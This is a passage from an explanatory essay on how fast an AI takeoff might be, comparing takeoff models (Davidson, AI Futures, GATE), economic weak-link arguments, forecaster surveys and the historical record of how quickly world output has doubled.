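The length of the takeoff depends heavily on that guess. In the calculation without AI help, crossing two orders of magnitude takes two to three years and crossing four takes eight. By the same arithmetic, crossing eight would take seventeen or eighteen years.

### What the AI Futures model changed

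Davidson's results are now mainly of historical interest. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), his preferred settings put AGI in 2040, but computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. With updated figures, Davidson's model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. An earlier takeoff is not necessarily a shorter one.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published a model to replace the one behind *AI 2027*, its scenario of a rapid takeoff. The new model's milestones differ from Davidson's. The first is an automated coder, which can replace the entire coding staff of a company building AGI. The second is an AI researcher that matches the best human in the field in "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The last is superintelligence, which the project defines as AI whose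 lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, published odds for the time from the automated coder to superintelligence. With his settings, the model gives a 26% chance that it takes under a year and a 43% chance that it takes under three, so its median is more than three years. His own odds are 30% and 60%, which put his median below three years. He raised the odds mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy, and because a company with vast amounts of AI labour could move to research that needs less computing power.

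A takeoff's duration depends heavily on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the last. In the *AI 2027* model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the new model, each would take 1.2 times as long if only research taste were improving. This difference matters more for larger improvements. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 1.4 years at a ratio of 0.7 and 3.7 years at 1.2, while ten take about 1.6 and 13 years respectively.

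Takeoffs in the full model are faster than research taste alone would make them, because computing power also grows and coding keeps improving. The modellers are very unsure of the ratio, which falls below 1 in 38% of their simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. They based their estimate of how fast research taste improves on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures, and this estimate accounts for most of the difference from their earlier, faster result. Correcting an error in January 2026 made the takeoff a little slower still. Even so, the new model gives a 38% chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the old model's median.

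They say that only some of their inputs come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo, who worked on the model, trusts its forecast of how long the takeoff lasts less than its forecast of when the takeoff happens. He didn't expect much evidence on the length to appear during 2026, and he thought that working out how to model a takeoff mattered more at this stage than finding better values for the inputs.

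Earlier takeoffs tend to be faster in both Davidson's model and the AI Futures model, contrary to the argument, associated with Altman, that an early takeoff would be slower because chips would still be scarce. In Davidson's model, if AGI is easy to train, the largest training run will still be using a small fraction of the world's chips when the takeoff begins, so companies can make much of the remaining progress by using more of them. Kokotajlo isn't sure that the tendency is right, because he shares the concern about scarce chips.

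GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, follows Davidson's general method. With its median inputs, it projects AGI in 2034. Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims that their model is a good guide to what happens after AI research is fully automated.

GATE does help show how much one of Davidson's guesses matters. Both models depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. At zero, extra work on one task can't make up for missing work on another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives GATE's value as 0.61, with an upper bound of 0.83. Davidson's power of three in the formula above corresponds to about 0.67. With half of all tasks automated and unlimited AI, research could rise eightfold under Davidson's value, sixfold under GATE's central value and nearly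 sixtyfold under its upper bound. Many economists choose lower values, at which the remaining tasks limit research much more.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

AI progress can speed up simply because companies keep adding chips and staff. To isolate the contribution of AI itself, economists ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the chips and the human researchers stayed the same. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It happens when

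r × e × c > 1

Here r is the number of times algorithms double in efficiency for each doubling of research effort. The rest of the feedback loop depends on e, which is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and c, which is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many AI benchmarks on one scale. They set r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set c at about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The condition then holds if e is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

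There was almost no direct evidence on e, so the estimate comes from a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, engineers estimated their gain from using Claude at about fourfold. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

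Ideas get harder to find, and when r is 1, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the research effort needed to keep improving at the same percentage rate. The same doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 9%, the better AI multiplies research effort by about 1.5, and more people and chips have to supply the rest, or progress slows. If each point raised research effort by 15%, the better AI would supply the whole doubling.

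By this calculation the condition doesn't hold today, and the true figure may be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. Labour is also only one input to research, so a fourfold gain for engineers increases total research effort less than fourfold.

On the other hand, 9% is an average over a period in which AI's usefulness was rising fast. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the rate would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months. They also cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. They don't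 rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Much of the uncertainty comes from figures that only the companies have. This is the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues found for the main inputs:

| Input | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold |
| Growth in staff at leading AI companies | 2-fold to 3-fold a year, from headcounts that don't separate out researchers |
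| Growth in the world's stock of AI chips | About 3.3-fold a year |
| Share of research budgets spent on running AI researchers | None |
| Rise in research effort as AI improves | Surveys and self-reports |
| How far extra labour can replace computing power for experiments | One attempt, with inconclusive results |

Tadepalli leaves the question more open by separating two kinds of improvement. AI can become able to do more kinds of research task, or it can get more done per chip on the tasks it already does. Self-sustaining acceleration needs both. If AI only gets more efficient, the tasks that still need people eventually limit the pace of research. If it only learns new tasks, the same number of chips is spread over more work, and the workforce of AI researchers doesn't grow.

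For each kind of improvement, Tadepalli calculates a return that has to exceed 1 for a self-sustaining acceleration. The return on efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The return on new tasks is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Both exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an acceleration, because the ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence and much of that evidence is poor. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from one input, the yearly gain in efficiency. A self-sustaining acceleration never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains, but occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

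Tadepalli's estimate of the return on new tasks may be less reliable than it looks. It is based on time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. Tadepalli uses the lengths of 96 of METR's test tasks to conclude that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. But METR chose those tasks to test models, and work inside an AI company may include many more long projects.

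The two papers disagree less than their headline results suggest. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI at its current level helps enough, while Tadepalli asks whether the loop would eventually sustain itself if recent trends continued, so they could both be right. Tadepalli's model also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which might stop an acceleration the model allows.

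A takeoff can meet the condition for an intelligence explosion and still be long. In Tadepalli's model, with a return of 2, the growth rate of AI technology eventually doubles each time cumulative research doubles. With a return of 1.07, it rises by only 5% per doubling, so ten doublings would make progress just 1.6 times as fast. Both cases count as an intelligence explosion, but people in the second might not notice any acceleration for a long time.

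### How short each round can get

Each round of improvement also takes time. Someone has to design, train and deploy the next system before it can help with the one after. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls this the generation time and argues that recent models neglect it. Those models mostly treat improvement as continuous, which in effect assumes that each gain starts to help immediately.

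Ord illustrates the effect with an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI does all the research needed to make chips faster, and each new generation of chips doubles the AI's speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point the chips would be infinitely fast.

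Nobody expects that to happen. In practice there is a shortest possible generation, perhaps because a factory needs refitting or a training run takes a certain number of weeks. Suppose chips have to become about a million times faster, which requires twenty doublings. With no minimum generation time, this takes just under four years. With a minimum of three months it takes 7.75 years, with six months it takes twelve, and with one year it takes twenty-one.

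The minimum length of a generation depends on what is being improved. Ord's examples range from seconds, for changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to the most advanced machines that print chips. The quick loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better and would probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changed. He thinks a likely path begins with growth at a human pace, speeds up as machines take over the work, and settles at a much faster but steady rate when generations can't get any shorter. On this path, growth eventually levels off as AI approaches some limit.

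Ord also gives a reason why economic models might overestimate how long takeoff lasts. Many of them treat better AI only as cheaper AI, so that the same chips do the work of more researchers, and leave out the possibility that the researchers also become more intelligent. An AI company could pursue both and would presumably choose the faster combination. Ord therefore regards these models as something of a lower bound on what might happen, though intelligence is much harder to measure than cost.

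### A century of technology in a few years

If a takeoff ends only when the world has been transformed, it continues after AI research is automated. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that AI could then compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Whether this is plausible depends on how much research a century of progress takes and how much AI could add.

If human research effort would otherwise grow by 4% a year, a century of it would total about 1,240 times the research people do in a year today. Fitting that into ten years would require about 124 times today's research effort each year. Davidson's "wild guess" was that with unlimited AI but no extra equipment, research on chips might go about 100 times as fast, while world output would rise only sixfold. If all research effort rose a hundredfold, that century of research would take a little over twelve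 years.

That calculation assumes that a hundred times as much research produces a hundred times as much progress. In practice, researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. If each doubling of effort raised the speed of progress by only about 40%, the century of progress would take 31 years, even with the same hundredfold increase in research. Nobody knows the right figure for technology as a whole, and many projects, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, can't go faster just because more researchers are available.

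Some fields would probably speed up much sooner than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect the first acceleration in work that a computer can easily check, such as software, mathematics and parts of chemistry. Progress might stay slow in subjects where answers are harder to check. A takeoff of AI research needs only the skills that AI research uses, so it could be over before most of the economy had sped up at all.

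## Why many economists expect much slower growth

World output doubles in four years only if it grows by about 19% a year, and most economists expect much slower growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to suppose that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even under that assumption, the economists' median forecast for American growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% a year, at which output takes twenty years to double. If they are right, growth will be far slower than in even the "slow" takeoff of the AI safety debate.

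Economists have practical reasons for such forecasts, including slow adoption by firms. They also have a theoretical reason to expect slower growth even if every firm adopted AI at once. Tasks that stay slow or costly, called weak links, limit total output however cheap the other tasks become.

### How weak links limit output

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti work out how much an economy gains when some of its tasks become free. The gain depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, as it does in Davidson's model. If the elasticity is 1 or more, making even one task free sends output to infinity. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite as long as any task remains scarce.

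Suppose an economy consists of ten equally productive tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Its output then follows the same arithmetic as the average speed of a journey with ten equal stretches. If five stretches suddenly take no time, the journey takes half as long and the average speed doubles, but it can't rise further until the other five get faster. Likewise, if half the tasks become free, output doubles and then stops growing. Spread over ten years, that is about 7% growth a year. If 80% of the tasks become free, output rises fivefold, or about 17% a year for ten years.

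In general, if tasks that make up a share s of all costs become free and the elasticity is σ, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s)) ^ (σ / (1 − σ))

With an elasticity of 0.5 the exponent is 1, which gives the figures above. Other values give very different results:

| Share of tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
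| 80% | 2 times | 5 times | 25 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 400 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so at that elasticity, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 2%. They also consider a much more ambitious case, in which AI does everything a person could do remotely with a computer, in unlimited amounts and for free. They suppose that this is half of the work done by labour, which earns about two-thirds of American income. Output then rises by only 18%, which over ten years adds less than two percentage points a year to growth.

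These sums cover a single step. Growth over a longer period depends on how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks. With an elasticity of 0.5, output doubles each time that share halves. Cutting the share from 20% to 10% therefore raises output by the same proportion as cutting it from 100% to 50%, though it means automating only a tenth of all tasks rather than half. If the share halves every twenty-five years, output grows by about 2.8% a year. If it halves every four years, output doubles every four years, as in Christiano's slow takeoff. If it gets stuck at 20%, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work. Jones and Tonetti suggest some tasks that may take decades to automate, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class.

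The formula also keeps the gains small by assuming that output on the remaining tasks stays fixed, as if everyone whose work AI took over stopped working. If those people all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, freeing half the tasks would also double the output of each of the others, and total output would quadruple. Freeing 80% would multiply it by 25. Over ten years, that is growth of 15% and 38% a year instead of 7% and 17%. Davidson's formula for AI research assumes that people do move, which is partly why it gives larger gains. Actual growth across an economy would probably fall somewhere in between, because an accountant would need more than a month to retrain as an electrician, and some accountants would never do it.

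### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti studied how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the American economy since 1950. They estimate that machines have improved at the tasks they do at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) in private business would have grown 87% less by 2023. Most of the growth came from automating more tasks, and much less came from improving machines at tasks they already did.

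They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, annual growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with steady growth. If the whole economy starts to automate as the computer industry has, growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. Income can't literally become infinite, but even in this extreme case, output would take more than seven years to double at the 2040 growth rate.

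Weak links delay fast growth in these simulations but don't necessarily prevent it. Under the cautious settings, if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking towards zero, growth eventually approaches 19% a year, which would double output every four years. However, this would happen too far in the future to affect anyone alive today.

The historical data behind the simulations is less reliable than the algebra. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation actually happened at half the pace ChatGPT estimated, their lower bound on the machines' advantage in private business drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They call the numbers preliminary. The fast simulation also implies growth of 4.2% a year from the start of the 2020s, while American growth averaged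 2.4% over the five years to 2025. This gap is evidence against the fast simulation as a description of the economy so far, but Jones and Tonetti meant it as an extreme case, and AI could still push the economy towards it.

### Acemoglu's estimate for one decade

In the best-known low forecast, the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to American productivity growth over ten years, or roughly 0.7% in total. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. For example, if AI affected tasks worth 5% of output and cut their cost by 14%, total productivity would rise by 0.7%. According to Karger and colleagues' summary of his reasoning, the result is small because most of the tasks now exposed to AI have little value, can't yet be automated reliably, or both.

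The calculation is a simple multiplication, so the result depends almost entirely on the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his figure. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) applies a similar method to newer evidence, from experiments in which consultants, data analysts and managers worked with AI models of different strengths. Each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by about 8%. Assuming this continues, the paper estimates a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, or 1.8% a year. That would be a large effect by the standards of economic policy, but still far short of a four-year doubling.

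Acemoglu's estimate covers only one decade and AI with modest capabilities. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that low estimates consider only recent models, such as GPT-4, while high ones assume that AGI arrives. His estimate is therefore weak evidence against a takeoff that starts in the mid-2030s, or earlier with much better systems. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* allows for better models, but it holds the economy's task structure fixed and leaves out any effect of AI on research, the feedback that produces fast growth in takeoff models.

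### Erdil's case for several decades

Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, took the prospect of AGI-like systems seriously but expected them to arrive late. His median estimate for the time until remote work is fully automated was about twenty years, and he gave a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less.

He started from revenue because he thought it was a more reliable guide than impressions of how clever a model seems. He estimated that wages for all the world's remote work total about $20 trillion a year. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, kept growing at its recent pace, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. But fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, then doubled at most twice more, after inflation, over the next quarter-century. With some slowdown of this kind, Nvidia would take two decades or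 more to reach $20 trillion. Its revenue is a rough guide, though, since it measures what companies spend on AI and not what they get out of it.

Erdil also doubted that AI could speed up its own development much by improving software alone. Research needs experiments, which need chips, and he expected shortages of chips and real-world data to limit progress long before a vast number of AI researchers made much difference. He gave about a 10% chance that within ten years algorithms would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of chips less than doubled. He called these arguments "not very strong".

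Erdil's last reason is Moravec's paradox, which says that much of what is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but Erdil put their advantage at less than tenfold on the kind of extended research that an AI agent does. He expected the advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on messier work. If AI needs at least as much computation as a human brain to do such work, replacing human workers would first require building enough chips to match the computation of their brains, which he thought would take about twenty years.

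Erdil's view is still compatible with a fast takeoff. He expects AI to automate the economy broadly, and its output to then pay for more chips, robots and research in an accelerating loop. He disagrees with the safety researchers mainly about timelines. If he is right, governments would have a couple of decades to prepare, but the takeoff might then be as short as the ones those researchers describe.

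### Replies from those who expect explosive growth

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu also wrote one of the main replies to the economists. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that if AI can do nearly all work, growth far beyond anything in recent history is about as likely as not by the end of the century. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that regulation, or a preference for things made by people, could keep AI out of large parts of the economy. They consider this a fairly weak objection, because the economy could still make "massive transitory gains" before those parts limited its growth.

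The worked example supports the economists who expect slower growth. If 80% of tasks become free over ten years, output grows by 17% a year, doubling about every four years and four months. Growth then stops without output ever doubling in a single year, so the economy narrowly misses Christiano's definition of a takeoff. But output would still have risen fivefold in a decade, and laws and institutions would have had to cope with most of what a "slow" takeoff involves. Weak links would make the transition gentle only if the elasticity were low or automation took much longer than ten years.

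Other critics think that Jones and Tonetti have the pace of automation wrong. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that their model contains nothing specific to AI. It has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where a breakthrough would be most valuable. It also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and its parameters are based on several decades of data, most of which predate the recent progress in AI. Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" to the model, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.

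The point about bottlenecks is the most persuasive. The scarcer a task becomes, the more a firm would pay to automate it, so firms should try hardest to automate the tasks that most limit growth. But high rewards don't guarantee success. Hospitals have long had good reason to want cheaper nursing, and they still rely on nurses. The digital workers help only with tasks they can do, so that suggestion amounts to a claim that the share of tasks left to people will shrink faster. Coey admits that listing extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

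*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, reaches a similar view less formally. It compares a forecast of at least 30% annual growth by 2040 with the 13% in the fastest scenario of the version of Jones and Tonetti's paper that it discusses, and attributes the difference to earlier automation. Davidson's takeoff model and GATE also contain weak links, but they produce short takeoffs because AI automates the remaining tasks within a few years and can eventually do all of them.

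### What forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey with outside economists. Respondents gave their best guesses for average annual growth in American output over 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. They did this first based on their own overall view, then assuming "rapid" progress, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The researchers told respondents that this scenario described what AI could do, and that regulation or other obstacles might delay its use.

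| Median forecast of annual growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

No group's median forecast is close to 9% annual growth, the rate at which output doubles in eight years. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth would exceed 7% in the late 2040s. Some of the AI experts forecast growth well above 10%.

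The economists took AI seriously. They gave a 61% chance to at least "moderate" progress by 2030, which includes software agents that can do almost any five-day freelance programming job. Their 2.5% growth forecast for the next few years is also higher than most official and commercial forecasts, which cluster around 2%. In their written explanations, they cited ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips as drags on growth. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, the fifth of respondents with the highest forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these drags.

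The sample has limits. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 121 took part, only two of them from the researchers' list of especially well-known economists. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited, although correcting for experience and region hardly changed the results.

The survey's only evidence on the arrival of AGI is its rapid scenario, which is close to some definitions of AGI. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance of being the best description of AI in 2030, superforecasters 13% and the public 18%. The 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines better than people at every task, and a 10% chance that this would happen by 2027. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who answer a differently worded question about the first "general AI system", gave a median of 2032 in April 2026,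 according to O'Neill and colleagues.

These dates have moved a great deal. In 2020, the Metaculus median was 2062. Between two surveys held one year apart, the researchers' median for machines better than people at every task moved thirteen years earlier, and their median for the full automation of labour moved forty-eight years earlier. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same.

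Such panels have too short a record on AI to show how far they should be trusted. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. Most superforecasters earned the title by answering geopolitical questions, and that skill may not carry over to a technology whose past trends keep failing to hold. Forecast dates have repeatedly moved earlier, which suggests that the people now answering the same questions think the older forecasts were too late. That is weaker evidence than a forecast checked against events, and it concerns AI capabilities rather than economic growth. The first of the survey's growth forecasts can't be checked until 2030.

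### What would decide between the two views

At growth of 2% to 4% a year, output takes between 18 and 35 years to double. Economists who expect growth in that range disagree about how fast the takeoff will be and aren't confusing two senses of "slow". Pointing out that a continuous takeoff can be short won't change their minds, because they have a reason to think this one won't be short.

Even if growth is slow, there might still be cause for urgency. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring some of the risks forward. An economy needs nearly all of its links to improve before it grows much faster, but breaking one can do great damage. A system that is superhuman only at software engineering would add little to output, yet a malicious user could turn it against the financial system or a virology laboratory. Low growth forecasts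 therefore offer some reassurance about disruption to jobs and industries, but much less about attacks.

Better AI models alone won't settle the argument over growth. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Growth figures will also take a long time to help. In Jones and Tonetti's cautious simulation, the path looks the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do everything or 3% of tasks always need people. If American growth stays near 2.5% until 2030, that will be evidence against their fast simulation, but not against a takeoff that begins a few years later.

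A more useful measure would be the share of work, weighted by wages, that still needs people. If it halved within four or five years, growth could stay slow only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were very low. Economists could estimate that elasticity from how spending shifted as some tasks became cheap. Capital's share of income would also help. In Jones and Tonetti's model, it approaches 100% if machines eventually take over every task, and zero if some tasks always need people. In American private business, it rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, though a rise of that size could have many causes.

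A takeoff confined to AI research would be visible inside AI companies first. Tadepalli thinks the most useful figure to track there would be the yearly gain in efficiency. Erdil's doubts can be tested even more directly. If a company's algorithms improved ten times as fast for several months on roughly the same chips, his case for a long wait would lose its main support. If companies had AI that could do almost everything their researchers do and progress hardly sped up, that would be strong evidence against the models that predict a takeoff of a few years.

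## How a four-year doubling compares with economic history

World output last doubled between 2000 and 2021, according to World Bank figures adjusted for inflation and price differences between countries. That doubling took 21 years, with average growth of about 3.4% a year. In a "slow" AI takeoff, output would double in four years.

For earlier periods, most writers on takeoff rely on the economist Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), which multiplies the world's estimated population by its estimated income per person. De Long published several versions, partly because it is hard to value goods that nobody could buy in 1800 at any price. His preferred version allows for such goods by adding a fourfold rise in output per person since 1800, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary. In that version, the fastest doubling of world output took about thirteen years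 and ended around 1970, compared with about fifteen years for the fastest doubling without the adjustment.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson, the economist who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, replaced the oldest population estimates in De Long's figures with newer ones, then fitted a few steady growth rates to the result. The table combines these world estimates with some of the fastest cases of national growth.

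| Economy and period | Years to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| World, hunting and gathering (Hanson) | about 230,000 | 0.0003% |
| World, farming (Hanson) | about 900 | 0.08% |
| World, the doubling that ended in 1800 (De Long) | about 130 | 0.5% |
| World, the doubling that began in 1800 (De Long) | 50 to 80 | 0.9% to 1.4% |
| Britain, 1820–1870 | about 34 | 2% |
| World, 2000–2021 | 21 | 3.4% |
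| World, fastest doubling, ending about 1970 (De Long) | 13 to 15 | 4.7% to 5.5% |
| South Korea, at its fastest | 6 to 7 | 10% to 12% |
| China since 1978, at its fastest | 6 to 7 | 10% to 12% |
| United States, 1938–1944 | 5 to 6 | 12% to 15% |
| World in a "slow" takeoff | 4 | 19% |

### How far to trust the early figures

Nobody measured the economic output of the ancient world. The Romans took censuses, but systematic estimates of national income did not begin until at least the 17th century, according to Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don't Know How Good We Have It*. Between 1820 and the Second World War, the world's population grew faster when average income was higher. De Long assumed that this had always been true and used population growth to estimate earlier incomes. In a 2014 reprint of the paper, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present*, he wrote that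 "lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air" by this kind of inference.

The population figures are not much more reliable. Toby Newberry's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) compared six datasets and found that all of them rest on educated guesswork. Most researchers had made small changes to older estimates, so the datasets agree largely because they draw on the same earlier work. One of the most widely used is a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who joked that they had occasionally "pulled figures out of the sky". They based their figures for the time before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today.

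Modest errors in these figures can change the conclusions drawn from them. De Long's source gives 170 million people in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, which means the population grew faster between those dates than in the ten thousand years before. If there were 255 million people in the year 1, it grew more slowly.

Figures for the past two centuries are better. Angus Maddison spent decades reconstructing national incomes, and researchers at Groningen have continued his work. GGDC's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that some places grew earlier but the world economy began to accelerate only after 1820. The world series in Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* uses World Bank data from 1990 onwards and extends it back to the year 1 with growth rates from two Maddison datasets.

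Uncertainty about the ancient figures matters a great deal for theories of why growth accelerated, but it hardly affects the comparison with a four-year doubling. For most of history, output grew mainly because population grew, and even a population with ample food and land doubles only about once in a generation. No farming civilisation could therefore have kept doubling its output every four years.

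### One country and the whole world

By Maddison's estimates, output in Britain, the centre of the Industrial Revolution, took about seventy years to double in the 18th century and about thirty-four years in the middle of the 19th.

Later industrialisers grew much faster because they could learn from countries that had already industrialised. South Korea and China bought foreign machines, copied foreign methods and sold to richer customers abroad. Official figures show each country's output doubling in six or seven years at its fastest, though some economists think the Chinese figures overstate growth.

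Among the large economies in the table, the United States came closest to doubling its output in four years. Its output grew by 17% to 19% each year from 1941 to 1943, but its best four-year gain was about 78%. The country began the boom with millions of people out of work, and the government bought much of the extra output as weapons and ships. The boom ended with the war, and output fell by more than a tenth in 1946.

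Some small countries have grown even faster. Guyana's output more than doubled between 2021 and 2023 as foreign companies expanded oil production off its coast. So one country's output can double within four years, and its people may become much richer. But Guyana has fewer than a million people, and the oil companies brought in equipment and expertise from economies thousands of times its size.

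The world as a whole cannot catch up by adopting technology from a richer economy. Even the fastest doubling of world output was partly catch-up, since Western Europe and Japan were rebuilding after the Second World War and adopting American methods. For output to double in four years, AI would have to drive growth in every country at once, as foreign technology did in South Korea. The average country would have to grow faster than China has in any year since its market reforms began in 1978.

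### Does history suggest another acceleration?

Hanson sees long-run growth as three modes (hunting, farming and industry), each more than a hundred times faster than the one before. His simpler model of the data adds the modes together and gives industry a doubling time of 15 years, but it requires an extra phase, with a doubling time of 58 years, that he finds hard to interpret. In his preferred model, the old and new economies complement each other, industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, and the present is the middle of a long transition.

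He then asked how fast a fourth mode would be if the next speed-up resembled an earlier one. The preferred version of the model gives doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, though in a later version of the paper Hanson wrote of doubling times in days. The simpler version gives about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years, depending on which past speed-up is repeated. The four-year figure comes from repeating the smallest speed-up. Its match with the four-year doubling discussed here is a coincidence, and it depends on the 58-year phase that Hanson couldn't explain.

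Two or three past transitions are a tiny sample, and the preferred model has since overestimated growth. In that model, the midpoint of the transition to industry fell in 2020, when the world economy should have been growing about 5.5% a year. It actually grew an average of about 3.4% a year between 2000 and 2025, and adding De Long's allowance for new goods would close only part of the gap.

Other researchers see a smooth acceleration instead of steps. David Roodman, who has modelled the same history, sets out his approach in the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a critique of such models by Ben Garfinkel. He relates the growth rate g to the level of output y:

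g = s × y^B

where s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady, and if B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, so the next doubling takes only about two-thirds as long.

A curve of this kind reaches infinity on a definite date, which was 2004 when Hanson fitted one. World growth has been slower since the 1970s than in the two decades before, which neither the smooth curve nor Hanson's preferred model predicted. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes and that the episodes may all be over. He also says "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics may be no better than an informal argument.

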